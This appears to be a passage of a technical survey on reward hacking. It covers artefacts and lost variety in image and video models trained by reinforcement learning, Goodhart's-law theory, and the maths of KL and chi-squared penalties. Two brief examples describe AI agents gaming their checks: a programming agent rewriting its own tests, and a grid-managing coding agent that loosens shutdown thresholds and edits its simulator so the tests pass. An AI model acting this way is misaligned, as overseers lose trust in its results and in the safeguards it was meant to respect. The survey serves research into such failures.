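TDPO-R, the version with resets, had higher outside scores than DDPO at the same training reward. It also beat AlignProp, which trains on the gradient of the reward. This held for three pairs of training and outside scores, and for eight animals that were not in the training prompts. Two of the pairs used HPSv2 and PickScore, which share an encoder family, so the best evidence is the third pair, in which the model was trained on aesthetic ratings and evaluated with ImageReward. In that setting, TDPO-R also did better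 than TDPO with a KL penalty.

The generated pictures are consistent with the curves. At an aesthetic score of about 7, DDPO gave animals similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even when the prompt was "shark". TDPO-R's pictures varied more. Later work has also rewarded intermediate steps. One example is *PAST* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which also ends the denoising early when the picture is clean and matches its prompt.

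### Distorted objects under every reward

The problem isn't specific to diffusion. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, studied Janus-Pro, which generates an image token by token, as a language model writes text. They trained it for about 3,000 steps on each of several rewards:

- HPS, which predicts human preference.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are there.
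- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether the picture matches the prompt.
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

Each model improved on the reward it was trained on. The models trained on the detector or ORM scored lower on human preference, aesthetics and image quality. The model trained on HPS improved on aesthetics but got worse at including the right objects, and its scores collapsed soon after step 1,200. Training on HPS and the detector together gave steadier, more moderate gains.

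Training on HPS produced pictures with vivid, over-saturated colours, while training on the detector and ORM produced simple scenes with the object in the centre. All the rewards, including the combination, led to distorted objects, such as impossible tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

To find out why no reward prevented this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but only one had visible artefacts. They counted how often each score was higher for the clean image, counting a tie as half.

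| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic rating | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Added artefact reward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, 53% is indistinguishable from guessing. For a handbag to the left of a toaster, HPS scored the clean picture 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290. The detector failed differently, usually giving both images the same score because it still detected a bent handbag as a handbag. When its scores differed, the clean image scored higher 78% of the time. These results also show the limits of cross-reward evaluation, since a developer could train on HPS, check the result with the aesthetic rating and the detector, and still get almost no warning of distorted objects.

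The artefact reward in the last row took little data to build. Hong and colleagues asked an existing vision-language model whether an image contained unrealistic artefacts, and used the probabilities of its two possible answers:

reward = p(no) / ( p(yes) + p(no) )

A program repeatedly rewrote the question put to that model, without retraining it, and used about 200 labelled images to find the wording that best separated clean pictures from flawed ones. The final question includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. If any of the test pairs also helped to choose the wording, the 80% figure is optimistic.

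They then trained Janus-Pro again with this reward added to the others. GPT-4o judged the results:

| Training reward | Realism, 1B model | Aesthetics, 1B model | Realism, 7B model | Aesthetics, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS + artefact reward | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
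| Grounding DINO + artefact reward | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| ORM + artefact reward | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

Adding the artefact reward increased realism in every case. When combined with HPS, it also lowered the aesthetic score, probably because the colours became less vivid. The results only partly support the claim that the original rewards had failed, because on the smaller model every reward raised realism above the starting level even without the artefact reward. The clearest decline was in the larger model, where HPS alone cut realism from 0.55 to 0.47. The larger model started out better, so a crude reward had less room to improve it and more room to make it worse.

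GPT-4o and the artefact reward are both based on vision-language models, so they may miss the same flaws. Ratings from people would be stronger evidence. The new reward also can't work alone, because a blank picture contains no artefacts.

Human labels show that training on a checkable reward can make an image model follow prompts more accurately. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version trained by Flow-GRPO on GenEval's checks, using 398 new prompts. When the prompt specified a position, a single image from the trained model was correct for 92% of prompts, while a person looking through eight images from the original model found a correct one for only 52%. On other kinds of prompt the advantage was much smaller, and three images from the original model were enough to match one from the trained model. These results don't contradict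 Hong and colleagues, because the labels recorded whether an image was correct, and an image can have the right objects in the right places and still be badly drawn.

### Loss of variety

Chen and colleagues use the term "preference mode collapse" for when a model converges on a narrow range of high-scoring pictures, for example with a single style or constant over-exposure. The reward's biases contribute, but even an accurate score could cause it. Suppose a generator draws a subject in two styles equally often, and one style scores 0.01 higher. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.002, the best policy makes the favoured style e^(0.01/0.002), or about 148, times as likely as the other, so it appears 99.3% of the time. People may like that style slightly more, but few would want it in nearly every picture. Liu, Huang and colleagues make a related point about GRPO in *DiverseGRPO*. GRPO scores each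 picture individually, so the reward doesn't reflect the variety of the group.

To measure the loss, Chen and colleagues built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts divided equally among four kinds of variety:

- **Faces.** The prompts describe people of different ages, ethnicities and features. A face-recognition network turns each generated face into a vector, and the score is the average similarity between pairs of vectors, so lower is better.
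- **Styles.** The prompts name 27 art styles. For each generated picture, a program finds the most similar painting in a large collection. The more different paintings it finds, the higher the score, which is scaled so that a set of real paintings would get 1.
- **Layouts.** The model draws several pictures for the same prompt, such as three boats on a white background. The score is 1 minus the average overlap between the positions of the objects.
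- **Tones.** The prompts ask for dim, muted, neon and other effects. The score adds up the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across the pictures.

These are the results for FLUX, with HPS-v2.1 as the only reward in the first three trained versions:

| Measure | Original FLUX | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | D²-Align (their remedy) | DanceGRPO, HPS-v2.1 + CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
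| Face similarity (lower is better) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 | 0.251 | 0.252 |
| Styles | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.253 | 0.108 |
| Layouts | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 | 0.636 | 0.523 |
| Tones | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 | 0.412 | 0.344 |

Flow-GRPO lost three-quarters of its style coverage and more than half its tonal range. Adding CLIP to the reward restored some of DanceGRPO's variety in faces, layouts and tones, but not in styles. Most of these prompts explicitly ask for variety, so the scores also measure how well a model follows instructions. A model that produces its usual glossy colours when asked for a black-and-white photograph is failing to follow the prompt as well as repeating the same style.

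Human evaluators also saw the difference. Twenty of them looked at 80 sets of pictures and chose the model that best delivered the requested variety. For tone, they chose the original FLUX 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%.

Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowers the HPS score of a glossy picture. Building on this, D²-Align learns a similar correction as a vector in the reward model's text encoding, freezes it, and then trains the generator on the corrected score. The evaluators preferred its pictures for all four kinds of variety. However, it reached only 0.343 on HPS-v2.1, compared with 0.367 for Flow-GRPO, so some of its advantage may come from having optimised less, which could be measured by comparing the two methods at equal HPS scores.

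### Video that stops moving

Several papers from 2026 report a failure specific to video, in which movement declines as the reward rises. In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator against a fixed reward model that scores the compressed video without decoding it, using the gradient of the reward rather than a policy gradient. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while a measure of movement fell from 68 to 28 and image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.2. A score for subject consistency rose, as expected when the subject barely moves. That run also included an ordinary training loss on real videos. Without that loss, the videos began to blur at about step 15, had grid patterns by step 24 and had collapsed by step 100.

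Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, looked for the cause in the rewards. They made three worse versions of each edited clip: one that held every second frame, one that held every fourth, and one frozen on the first frame. A reward combining several common measures scored one of the worse versions highest 97% of the time. People preferred the original edited clip to even the mildest of these versions in 96% of votes.

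The main cause was the part of the reward that measures smoothness by comparing neighbouring frames, because identical frames are perfectly smooth. Removing it lowered the figure from 97% to 62%. With three altered clips and one original, random choice would pick an altered clip 75% of the time, so the 76% and 80% that Li and colleagues found for two learned video rewards suggest insensitivity to motion more than a bias towards still clips. But one of those rewards has a separate score for motion quality, and that score favoured an altered clip 98% of the time. *GraftOOD* (2026) reports the same problem in training, where optimising a motion-quality score raised the score but reduced movement. A likely reason is that generated movement often contains visible errors, and a still clip has none.

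Training sometimes exploits this bias. When Li and colleagues used reward gradients to fine-tune one video model on the combined reward, movement fell by 61% while the videos matched the prompt better. On a second model, tested with only eight source clips, the same reward increased movement by 19%. Choosing the best of several ordinary outputs caused no comparable loss of movement, probably because few of them were frozen.

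### Visible signs to check for

It helps to generate the same prompts from the same starting noise at every checkpoint and lay the results out in rows, so that gradual changes stand out. A separate sheet of many different prompts from the latest checkpoint shows whether the pictures have become alike. Some prompts should come from outside the training set, because Black and colleagues found that changes learned on 45 animals spread to other animals and, less strongly, to everyday objects. If any of these signs grows as the reward rises, someone should compare the pictures with those from earlier checkpoints before training continues:

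- Fine grain, blur or a regular grid, especially in areas that should be smooth, such as sky and skin.
- Backgrounds that become plainer or disappear. Wang and colleagues list completely blank images among the extreme cases.
- Words or numbers that the prompt did not request.
- Photographs that turn into drawings or cartoons.
- Over-saturated colours, glossy surfaces or over-exposure, particularly when the prompt asks for something dim or muted.
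- The same face, lighting or composition for different prompts.
- Extra limbs, merged bodies and bent tools. These are easiest to find by zooming in on hands and on places where two objects touch.
- In 3D models, a second face on the back of the head. This can happen when the reward scores flat views of the object.
- In video, held frames or subjects that hardly move. Stepping through a clip frame by frame shows this more clearly than a single still.

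## Theories of when a proxy reward fails

Heavily optimising a proxy reward often lowers true quality, but not always. For example, the largest model that Rafailov and colleagues trained with IPO hardly deteriorated. Several theories attribute this difference to the kind of error in the proxy. The simplest assumes that the error is random.

### Random error alone

Let V be an output's true reward and X the proxy's error, so that the proxy reward is U = V + X. Suppose that V and X are independent and that both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues give the average true reward of the outputs that score u:

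average V given u = mean of V + (u − mean of U) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If V and X have equal variances, the fraction is one half. An output that scores 3 points above average on the proxy then has an expected true reward only 1.5 points above average, because half of the excess is expected to be error. Raising the proxy score to 6 points above average raises the expected true reward to 3 points above average.

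This model therefore predicts that the gap between proxy and true reward widens with optimisation, but that more proxy reward always means more true reward. Gao and colleagues prove nearly the same result for small, bounded errors of any shape. They suggest that this kind of error explains why gold scores rise more slowly than proxy scores even at the start of training.

Random error can lead to the wrong choice when some outputs have noisier scores than others. Suppose true reward has mean 0 and variance 1. An output that scores 3.0 with an error variance of 1 has an expected true reward of 1.5. One that scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected true reward of 2.0, so the lower-scoring output is the better choice.

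Since gold scores do fall in experiments, at least one of the model's assumptions must be false. The error may not be normally distributed, or it may depend on the true reward.

### The four Goodhart effects

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure stops working once someone optimises it:

- **Regressional.** The proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting for the proxy also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In reward models, noisy labels have this effect, and the winner of best-of-n is usually less good than its score.
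- **Extremal.** The proxy tracks the goal over ordinary outputs but not over extreme ones. The summariser that wrote "stubbornly postponees" had drifted into such extremes.
- **Causal.** The proxy and the goal go together for some other reason, so changing one does not change the other. Informative answers tend to be long, but making an answer longer does not make it informative.
- **Adversarial.** The system being scored manipulates the measure, as when a programming agent rewrites its own tests.

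A single failure can involve several of these types of error. For example, a bias towards length can start as a causal error and become an extremal one when the answers grow longer than any the labellers compared.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in their gold scores mainly to the extremal effect. They expect causal errors to behave like regressional ones, which make optimisation less efficient but do not reverse its benefits. They infer this by elimination and did not measure the effects separately.

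The four categories help diagnose failures, but predicting how far we can optimise a given proxy before it fails requires more precise assumptions about its error.

### Rare but enormous errors

Independent errors can cause true reward to decline as selection gets stricter if a few of them are very large. Suppose true reward is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy is exact except that one output in a thousand, chosen at random, gets 20 extra points. Outputs whose proxy score exceeds 1 have an average true reward of 1.52. Raising the threshold to 2 increases the average to 2.27, but it falls to 1.89 at a threshold of 3 and 0.13 at a threshold of 4. As the threshold rises, fewer outputs pass on true reward alone, while almost all those with the extra points still pass and eventually make up most of the outputs kept.

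A heavy-tailed error in a proxy reward has no upper limit, and its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the true reward's, the highest proxy scores correlate negatively with true reward. If the error is normally distributed, the proxy only becomes less informative among the highest scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls Goodhart's law "strong" when further optimisation does harm, "weak" when it achieves nothing, and "benign" when it remains useful.

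Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail to prevent the harmful case, even though it keeps the model close to the reference model. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any target reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

The proof constructs such a policy. It takes all outputs that score above some high cut-off t and raises their total probability to c/t. Since each of them scores at least t, together they contribute at least c to the average reward. The cost is approximately

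KL ≈ (c/t) · log( (c/t) / (reference probability of scoring above t) )

The table gives the full KL divergence for c = 10 under two possible tails. Every policy in the table has an average proxy reward of at least 10.

| Cut-off t | New probability above t | KL if the tail is t⁻³ (heavy) | KL if the tail is e⁻ᵗ (light) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
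| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, raising the cut-off reduces the KL divergence needed to reach the same reward, whereas with the light tail the divergence needed never falls below a certain level. A policy that has moved only 0.0003 nats from the reference model can't have improved much on a light-tailed true reward. If that reward is normally distributed, the square-root bound in KL limits the gain to 0.024 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues call this failure "catastrophic Goodhart", although the true reward returns to the reference model's level rather than falling below it.

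They also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. If both are normally distributed, for example, an extremely high sum of the two most likely comes from both being large, whereas if the error is heavy-tailed, it most likely comes from one enormous error.

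The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the table's last row, the reference model produces an output above the cut-off once in 10¹⁸ attempts, so policy-gradient training would never sample one unless it got there through easier steps. Kwa and colleagues think the KL divergence is more likely to grow during training than to shrink to zero. Bounding the reward removes the problem but is sometimes a mistake. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to stop a large loss from becoming a ruinous one.

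Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with Starling. The scores looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They then used an automated search to find token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's ordinary text, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to produce it. Training the model to produce it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

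These results suggest that heavy tails were not the main danger for those two models. However, the experiments measured the proxy's total score, not its error, which nobody can observe without knowing the true reward. A sample of 16,000 texts also provides little evidence about outputs that occur once in a billion, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

### Errors that depend on quality

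If reward models have light-tailed errors, the falling gold scores need another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the error depends on the true reward, or that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

They give an example with errors that seem harmless. True reward is again normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy is exact for outputs whose true reward is more than one standard deviation from the mean in either direction, and has an error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for the rest. It is therefore right on average at every level of quality, and its errors have light tails. The table shows the average true reward of outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. The second row shows the same average when every output gets the same noise.

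| Proxy threshold | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only on middling outputs | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Same noise on all outputs | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1.34 |

Selection works well up to a threshold of 1, because it keeps all the good outputs. Beyond that it discards them, since an output of quality 2 scores exactly 2, while a middling output can score 4 by luck. The true reward then recovers slightly, because the luckiest middling outputs tend to be the better ones. In the limit, the true reward approaches 1, the top of the middling range, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state. Their main point still holds, because with independent noise the true reward would grow without limit.

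Scores that are less reliable for mediocre outputs than for excellent ones are therefore enough to make the true reward decline, even without heavy tails or a bias in the proxy. Wahi cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of methods that select outputs without training, in which the true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the classification of tails to errors that are not independent.

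Nobody can test whether a proxy's error is independent of the true reward without knowing the true reward, but a gold reward model allows a partial test. A researcher could subtract the gold score from a rescaled proxy score and check whether the spread of the differences changes with quality. Kwa and colleagues instead inferred the dependence from the decline itself.

### Proxies that work only near the reference model

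Laidlaw and colleagues drop the assumption of independence. They require only that the proxy and true reward have a positive correlation r over the reference model's outputs, and they derive a lower bound on the change in true reward. The proof is a few lines long for a model that writes a single reply.

Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference model. Then

proxy = r · true + √(1 − r²) · e

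The remainder e also has mean 0 and variance 1, and it has no correlation with the true reward over the reference model's outputs. Training can raise the average of e, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that rise to √χ². The chi-squared divergence is

χ² = average of ( π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1 ) over outputs from the trained model

Rearranging gives

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

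If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have risen. The earlier example with replies A, B and C, where r was 0.72, shows how the bound behaves. The last two columns are in the original units.

| β | KL | χ² | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.69 | at least +0.057 | +0.084 |
| 0.02 | 0.66 | 1.15 | at least +0.045 | +0.053 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.27 | at least −0.057 | −0.052 |
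| 0.005 | 2.21 | 13.3 | at least −0.320 | −0.263 |

In this example, the guarantee turns negative at the same step as the true change. The two will not always match so closely, and using the guarantee requires an estimate of r, which a designer could get by having careful judges rate a sample of the reference model's outputs.

The case for penalising χ² instead of KL rests on the same formula. An output that training has made 1,000 times as likely enters the KL average as log 1,000, or 6.9, and the χ² average as about 1,000. In the earlier example, where disastrous replies became 10,000 times as common, the KL divergence rose by only 0.08 nats, but χ² rose by about 100. A χ² penalty also blocks Kwa and colleagues' construction, provided the proxy has a finite variance. With the t⁻³ tail and a cut-off of 1,000, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats has a χ² of about 100,000. If the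 variance is infinite, a χ² penalty can fail in the same way as a KL penalty.

For systems that take many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues measure the χ² divergence between policies' occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. Small changes in individual actions can add up and lead to very different situations. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward was higher for cheaper treatment, and a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. A chatbot that writes one reply doesn't have this problem, because the reply is the whole outcome, but agents that use tools over many steps may have it.

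"Correlated Proxies" tests the assumption that the proxy correlates with the true reward under the reference policy. The tests used simulators of traffic, a pandemic and diabetes treatment, a small grid world, and language models with a larger reward model as the gold reward. The assumption held in every case, and optimising the proxy without a penalty left the true reward lower than at the start. In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed, and self-driving cars raised it by blocking the on-ramps so that traffic on the motorway could move freely. For the language models, the gold score fell from 16.37 to 9.16 without a penalty. With a well-chosen coefficient, both the KL and the χ² penalty prevented this fall, and χ² did slightly better.

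This is the most direct evidence from language models for any of these theories, but it relies on a gold model. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the comparison with training directly on the gold reward because they found that enough optimisation could exploit the gold model too.

### The geometry of a decline

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the decline without assuming random errors. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are its occupancy measure. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in the same space. Optimising the reward means moving as far as possible in that direction without leaving the solid.

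With one decision and three possible actions, the solid is a triangle. Suppose that actions A, B and C have true rewards of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6 and proxy rewards of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.8. Once projected onto the triangle, the two reward directions are 29.4 degrees apart. Training starts with all three actions equally likely and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest:

| Point in training | A | B | C | Proxy reward | True reward |
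|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| B reaches zero | 0.462 | 0 | 0.538 | 0.754 | 0.738 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.600 |

While the policy is inside the triangle, it can move straight in the proxy's direction, and any true reward whose direction is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's must also rise. When B reaches zero, the policy is on an edge and can raise the proxy only by moving along that edge towards C, which lowers the true reward.

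Each time the path hits another face, the proxy gains less per unit of distance. Karwowski and colleagues use this to decide when to stop. If the angle between the proxy and true reward is at most θ, training should stop when

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ · (length of the projected proxy reward)

A step that gains so little proxy reward is nearly at right angles to the proxy's direction, so some reward within an angle θ of the proxy must decrease along that step. In the example, the limit is a gain of 0.263 per unit of distance. The first part of the path gains 0.535 and the second gains 0.071, so the rule stops exactly at the peak.

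Experiments tested the theory on small simulated worlds: grids, cliffs, trees, and random environments with up to 512 states. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every fall, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it is designed to prevent a fall for every possible true reward within the angle.

None of these experiments used a language model or a diffusion model. A language model can produce too many texts to list its occupancy measure, so the distances would have to be estimated from samples. The rule's guarantee also no longer holds if the designer underestimates θ. The explanation of why gains reverse may still apply to these models. In the earlier example with replies A, B and C, the true reward also began to fall once B had become very rare.

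### Why almost every proxy is hackable

A proxy reward is unhackable if it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that few proxies meet this condition on any set of policies that includes every small variation on at least one policy, as the set of all randomised policies does. On such a set, either an unhackable proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

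Their cleaning robot example shows that allowing random behaviour can make the proxy and true rewards rank two policies in opposite orders. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned out of the attic, bedroom and kitchen, while the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, no two policies are ranked in opposite orders. If it can act randomly, it could clean the attic half the time and otherwise do nothing, which earns 0.5 on both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so it ranks below the random policy on the proxy but above it on the true reward.

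The general proof relies on both rewards being linear in the occupancy measure. Unless the two reward directions are the same, some small change to a policy raises one reward and lowers the other. Considering only policies with nearly the highest proxy reward does not rule out such changes, because that set also contains small changes in every direction.

Language models and diffusion models are randomised policies, so the theorem seems to make every practical proxy for them hackable. A hackable reward need not lead to hacking, however. Skalse and colleagues consider their definition arguably too strict, because it counts behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which training is unlikely to find. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers only two policies, the reference policy and the best policy for the repaired proxy. For these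 two, unhackability mainly requires that optimising the proxy does not lower the true reward, which is a much more realistic aim.

### How much a safe reward would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain if a very capable agent will optimise it fully. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent achieves them. In their example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and edits the simulator so the tests still pass.

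Their main theorem gives a lower bound:

information needed ≥ (1/p) · KL( s ‖ q )

Here s is the lowest acceptable average true reward, and q is slightly above what the agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary, unrelated reward. KL(s ‖ q) is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities s and q, and p is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome.

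The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. In a simplified version of the proof, outcomes fall at random into 1/p groups, and only one group turns out to be attainable. The proxy must therefore pick out a good outcome in every group, which takes separate information for each group.

Suppose s = 0.5, q = 0.001 and p is one in a million. The coin term is about 4 bits, so the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. A comparison between two outputs conveys at most 1 bit, so this would take at least 4 million comparisons, about 60 times as many as Stiennon and colleagues collected. Marklund and colleagues get millions or billions of terabytes for the coding agent because they assume that it takes terabytes to specify one outcome. The strength of the conclusion depends on such quantities, which they illustrate but do not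 measure. A reward model built on a pretrained language model also starts with a lot of information about human preferences from its training text.

The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, whereas real reward models generalise. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes that share the same value, but argue that the extension helps little if similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. They report no experiments, so the assumptions remain untested on large models.

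In their other main result, a KL penalty keeps an agent close to a starting policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or the designer's preferences. If some of the best such policies are better than others, even a very small amount of information is enough to build a proxy that improves on the starting policy, provided the penalty is strong enough. This is consistent with the early rise in the gold-score curves. But the proof shows only that a suitable proxy and penalty exist, not how strong the penalty should be for a proxy the designer already has.

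## Limiting how far the model moves: KL penalties, clipping and stopping

Engineers have to find the right strength for a KL penalty by experiment. They can also clip each update, stop training early, or use newer methods meant to limit only the harmful changes.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, training with a penalty maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

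Now define a distribution π* by multiplying each reference probability by e^(r/β) and dividing by the total:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β · ln( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β · ln Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective makes the reference probabilities cancel:

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so π* is the unique best policy.

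Suppose the reference model gives replies A, B and C with probabilities 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −2, so the proxy is accurate for A and B but overrates C by 5.

| β | A | B | C | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (reference model) | 0.690 | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.561 | 0.402 | 0.036 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
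| 1 | 0.404 | 0.478 | 0.118 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.319 | 0.581 | 2.19 | 2.06 | −0.84 |

With a strong penalty, the true reward rises because most of the probability that leaves A goes to B. It peaks at β of about 1.9. With a weaker penalty, the growth of C lowers the true reward by more than the growth of B raises it.

The relative probability of two replies has a simple form:

π*(C) / π*(B) = (0.01 / 0.30) · e^(2/β)

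A larger β shrinks the exponent but never changes its sign, so C gains on B for any β. C stays rare under a strong penalty only because the reference model seldom wrote it. The penalty would hold back an excellent reply just as much if the reference model gave it one time in a hundred. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) concludes from this ratio that the penalty is useful only for outputs that the proxy overrates, and that a fixed reference model becomes more of an obstacle as the trained model overtakes it. The same exponential causes preference mode collapse, in which a tiny difference in score gives one style nearly all the probability.

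### Holding the divergence at a target

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β during training:

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2
new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

If the target is 8 nats and the current divergence is 12, the raw error is 0.5. The limit cuts this to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At that rate β doubles in about 35 updates. If the divergence is 8.4 nats, the error is 0.05 and β rises by 0.5%.

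The controller also lowers β when the divergence is below the target, so the target is not just an upper limit. At the start of training the divergence is zero, so β falls by 2% per update until the divergence nears the target. If quality peaks at 5 nats, a controller with a target of 8 nats will loosen the penalty until the model has passed the peak.

### Estimating the penalty from samples

Programs commonly use one of three estimates of the divergence, given here for a single sampled token:

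k1 = ln( π / π_ref )
k2 = ½ · k1²
k3 = π_ref / π − 1 + k1

For the β = 1 policy in the example, k1 and k3 both average 0.30, the correct divergence, while k2 averages 0.47. Many programs use k3 because it varies less between samples and is never negative. But training depends on the gradient of the penalty, which can be inaccurate even when the divergence estimate is good.

The correct gradient is the average of k1 · ∇ln π. If a program subtracts the estimate from the reward, it multiplies ∇ln π by the estimate. If it adds the estimate to the loss instead, it differentiates the estimate itself, which produces a different multiplier. The table gives the multipliers for the same β = 1 policy and the training results from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), which did not test k2.

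| Estimate and position | A | B | C | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | −0.53 | 0.47 | 2.47 | correct | stable |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | zero on average | unstable |
| k2 in the loss | −0.53 | 0.47 | 2.47 | correct | – |
| k3 in the reward | 0.17 | 0.09 | 1.55 | wrong | collapsed |
| k3 in the loss | −0.71 | 0.37 | 0.92 | wrong | stable |

PPO for language models normally uses k1 in the reward, which is correct. With k1 in the loss, every reply gets the same multiplier, so the penalty cancels out on average and adds only noise. Shah and colleagues trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with k1 in the loss. Training became unstable at two of the four values of β for one model and at three of the four for the other.

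Training with k3 in the reward probably collapses because k3 penalises replies that have become too rare. If a reply is ten times rarer than under the reference model, its k3 is 10 − 1 − 2.3 = 6.7. This large penalty makes the reply rarer still, when it should become more common again.

Standard GRPO uses k3 in the loss, which gives a multiplier that can never exceed 1, however much more likely a reply has become. For a reply that is now 1,000 times as likely, the correct multiplier is 6.9, so GRPO's penalty resists the sudden growth of a rare exploit much less than it should. Training with k3 in the loss was stable in Shah and colleagues' experiments, but the settings with a correct gradient produced better models, both on mathematics and on college science questions outside the training task.

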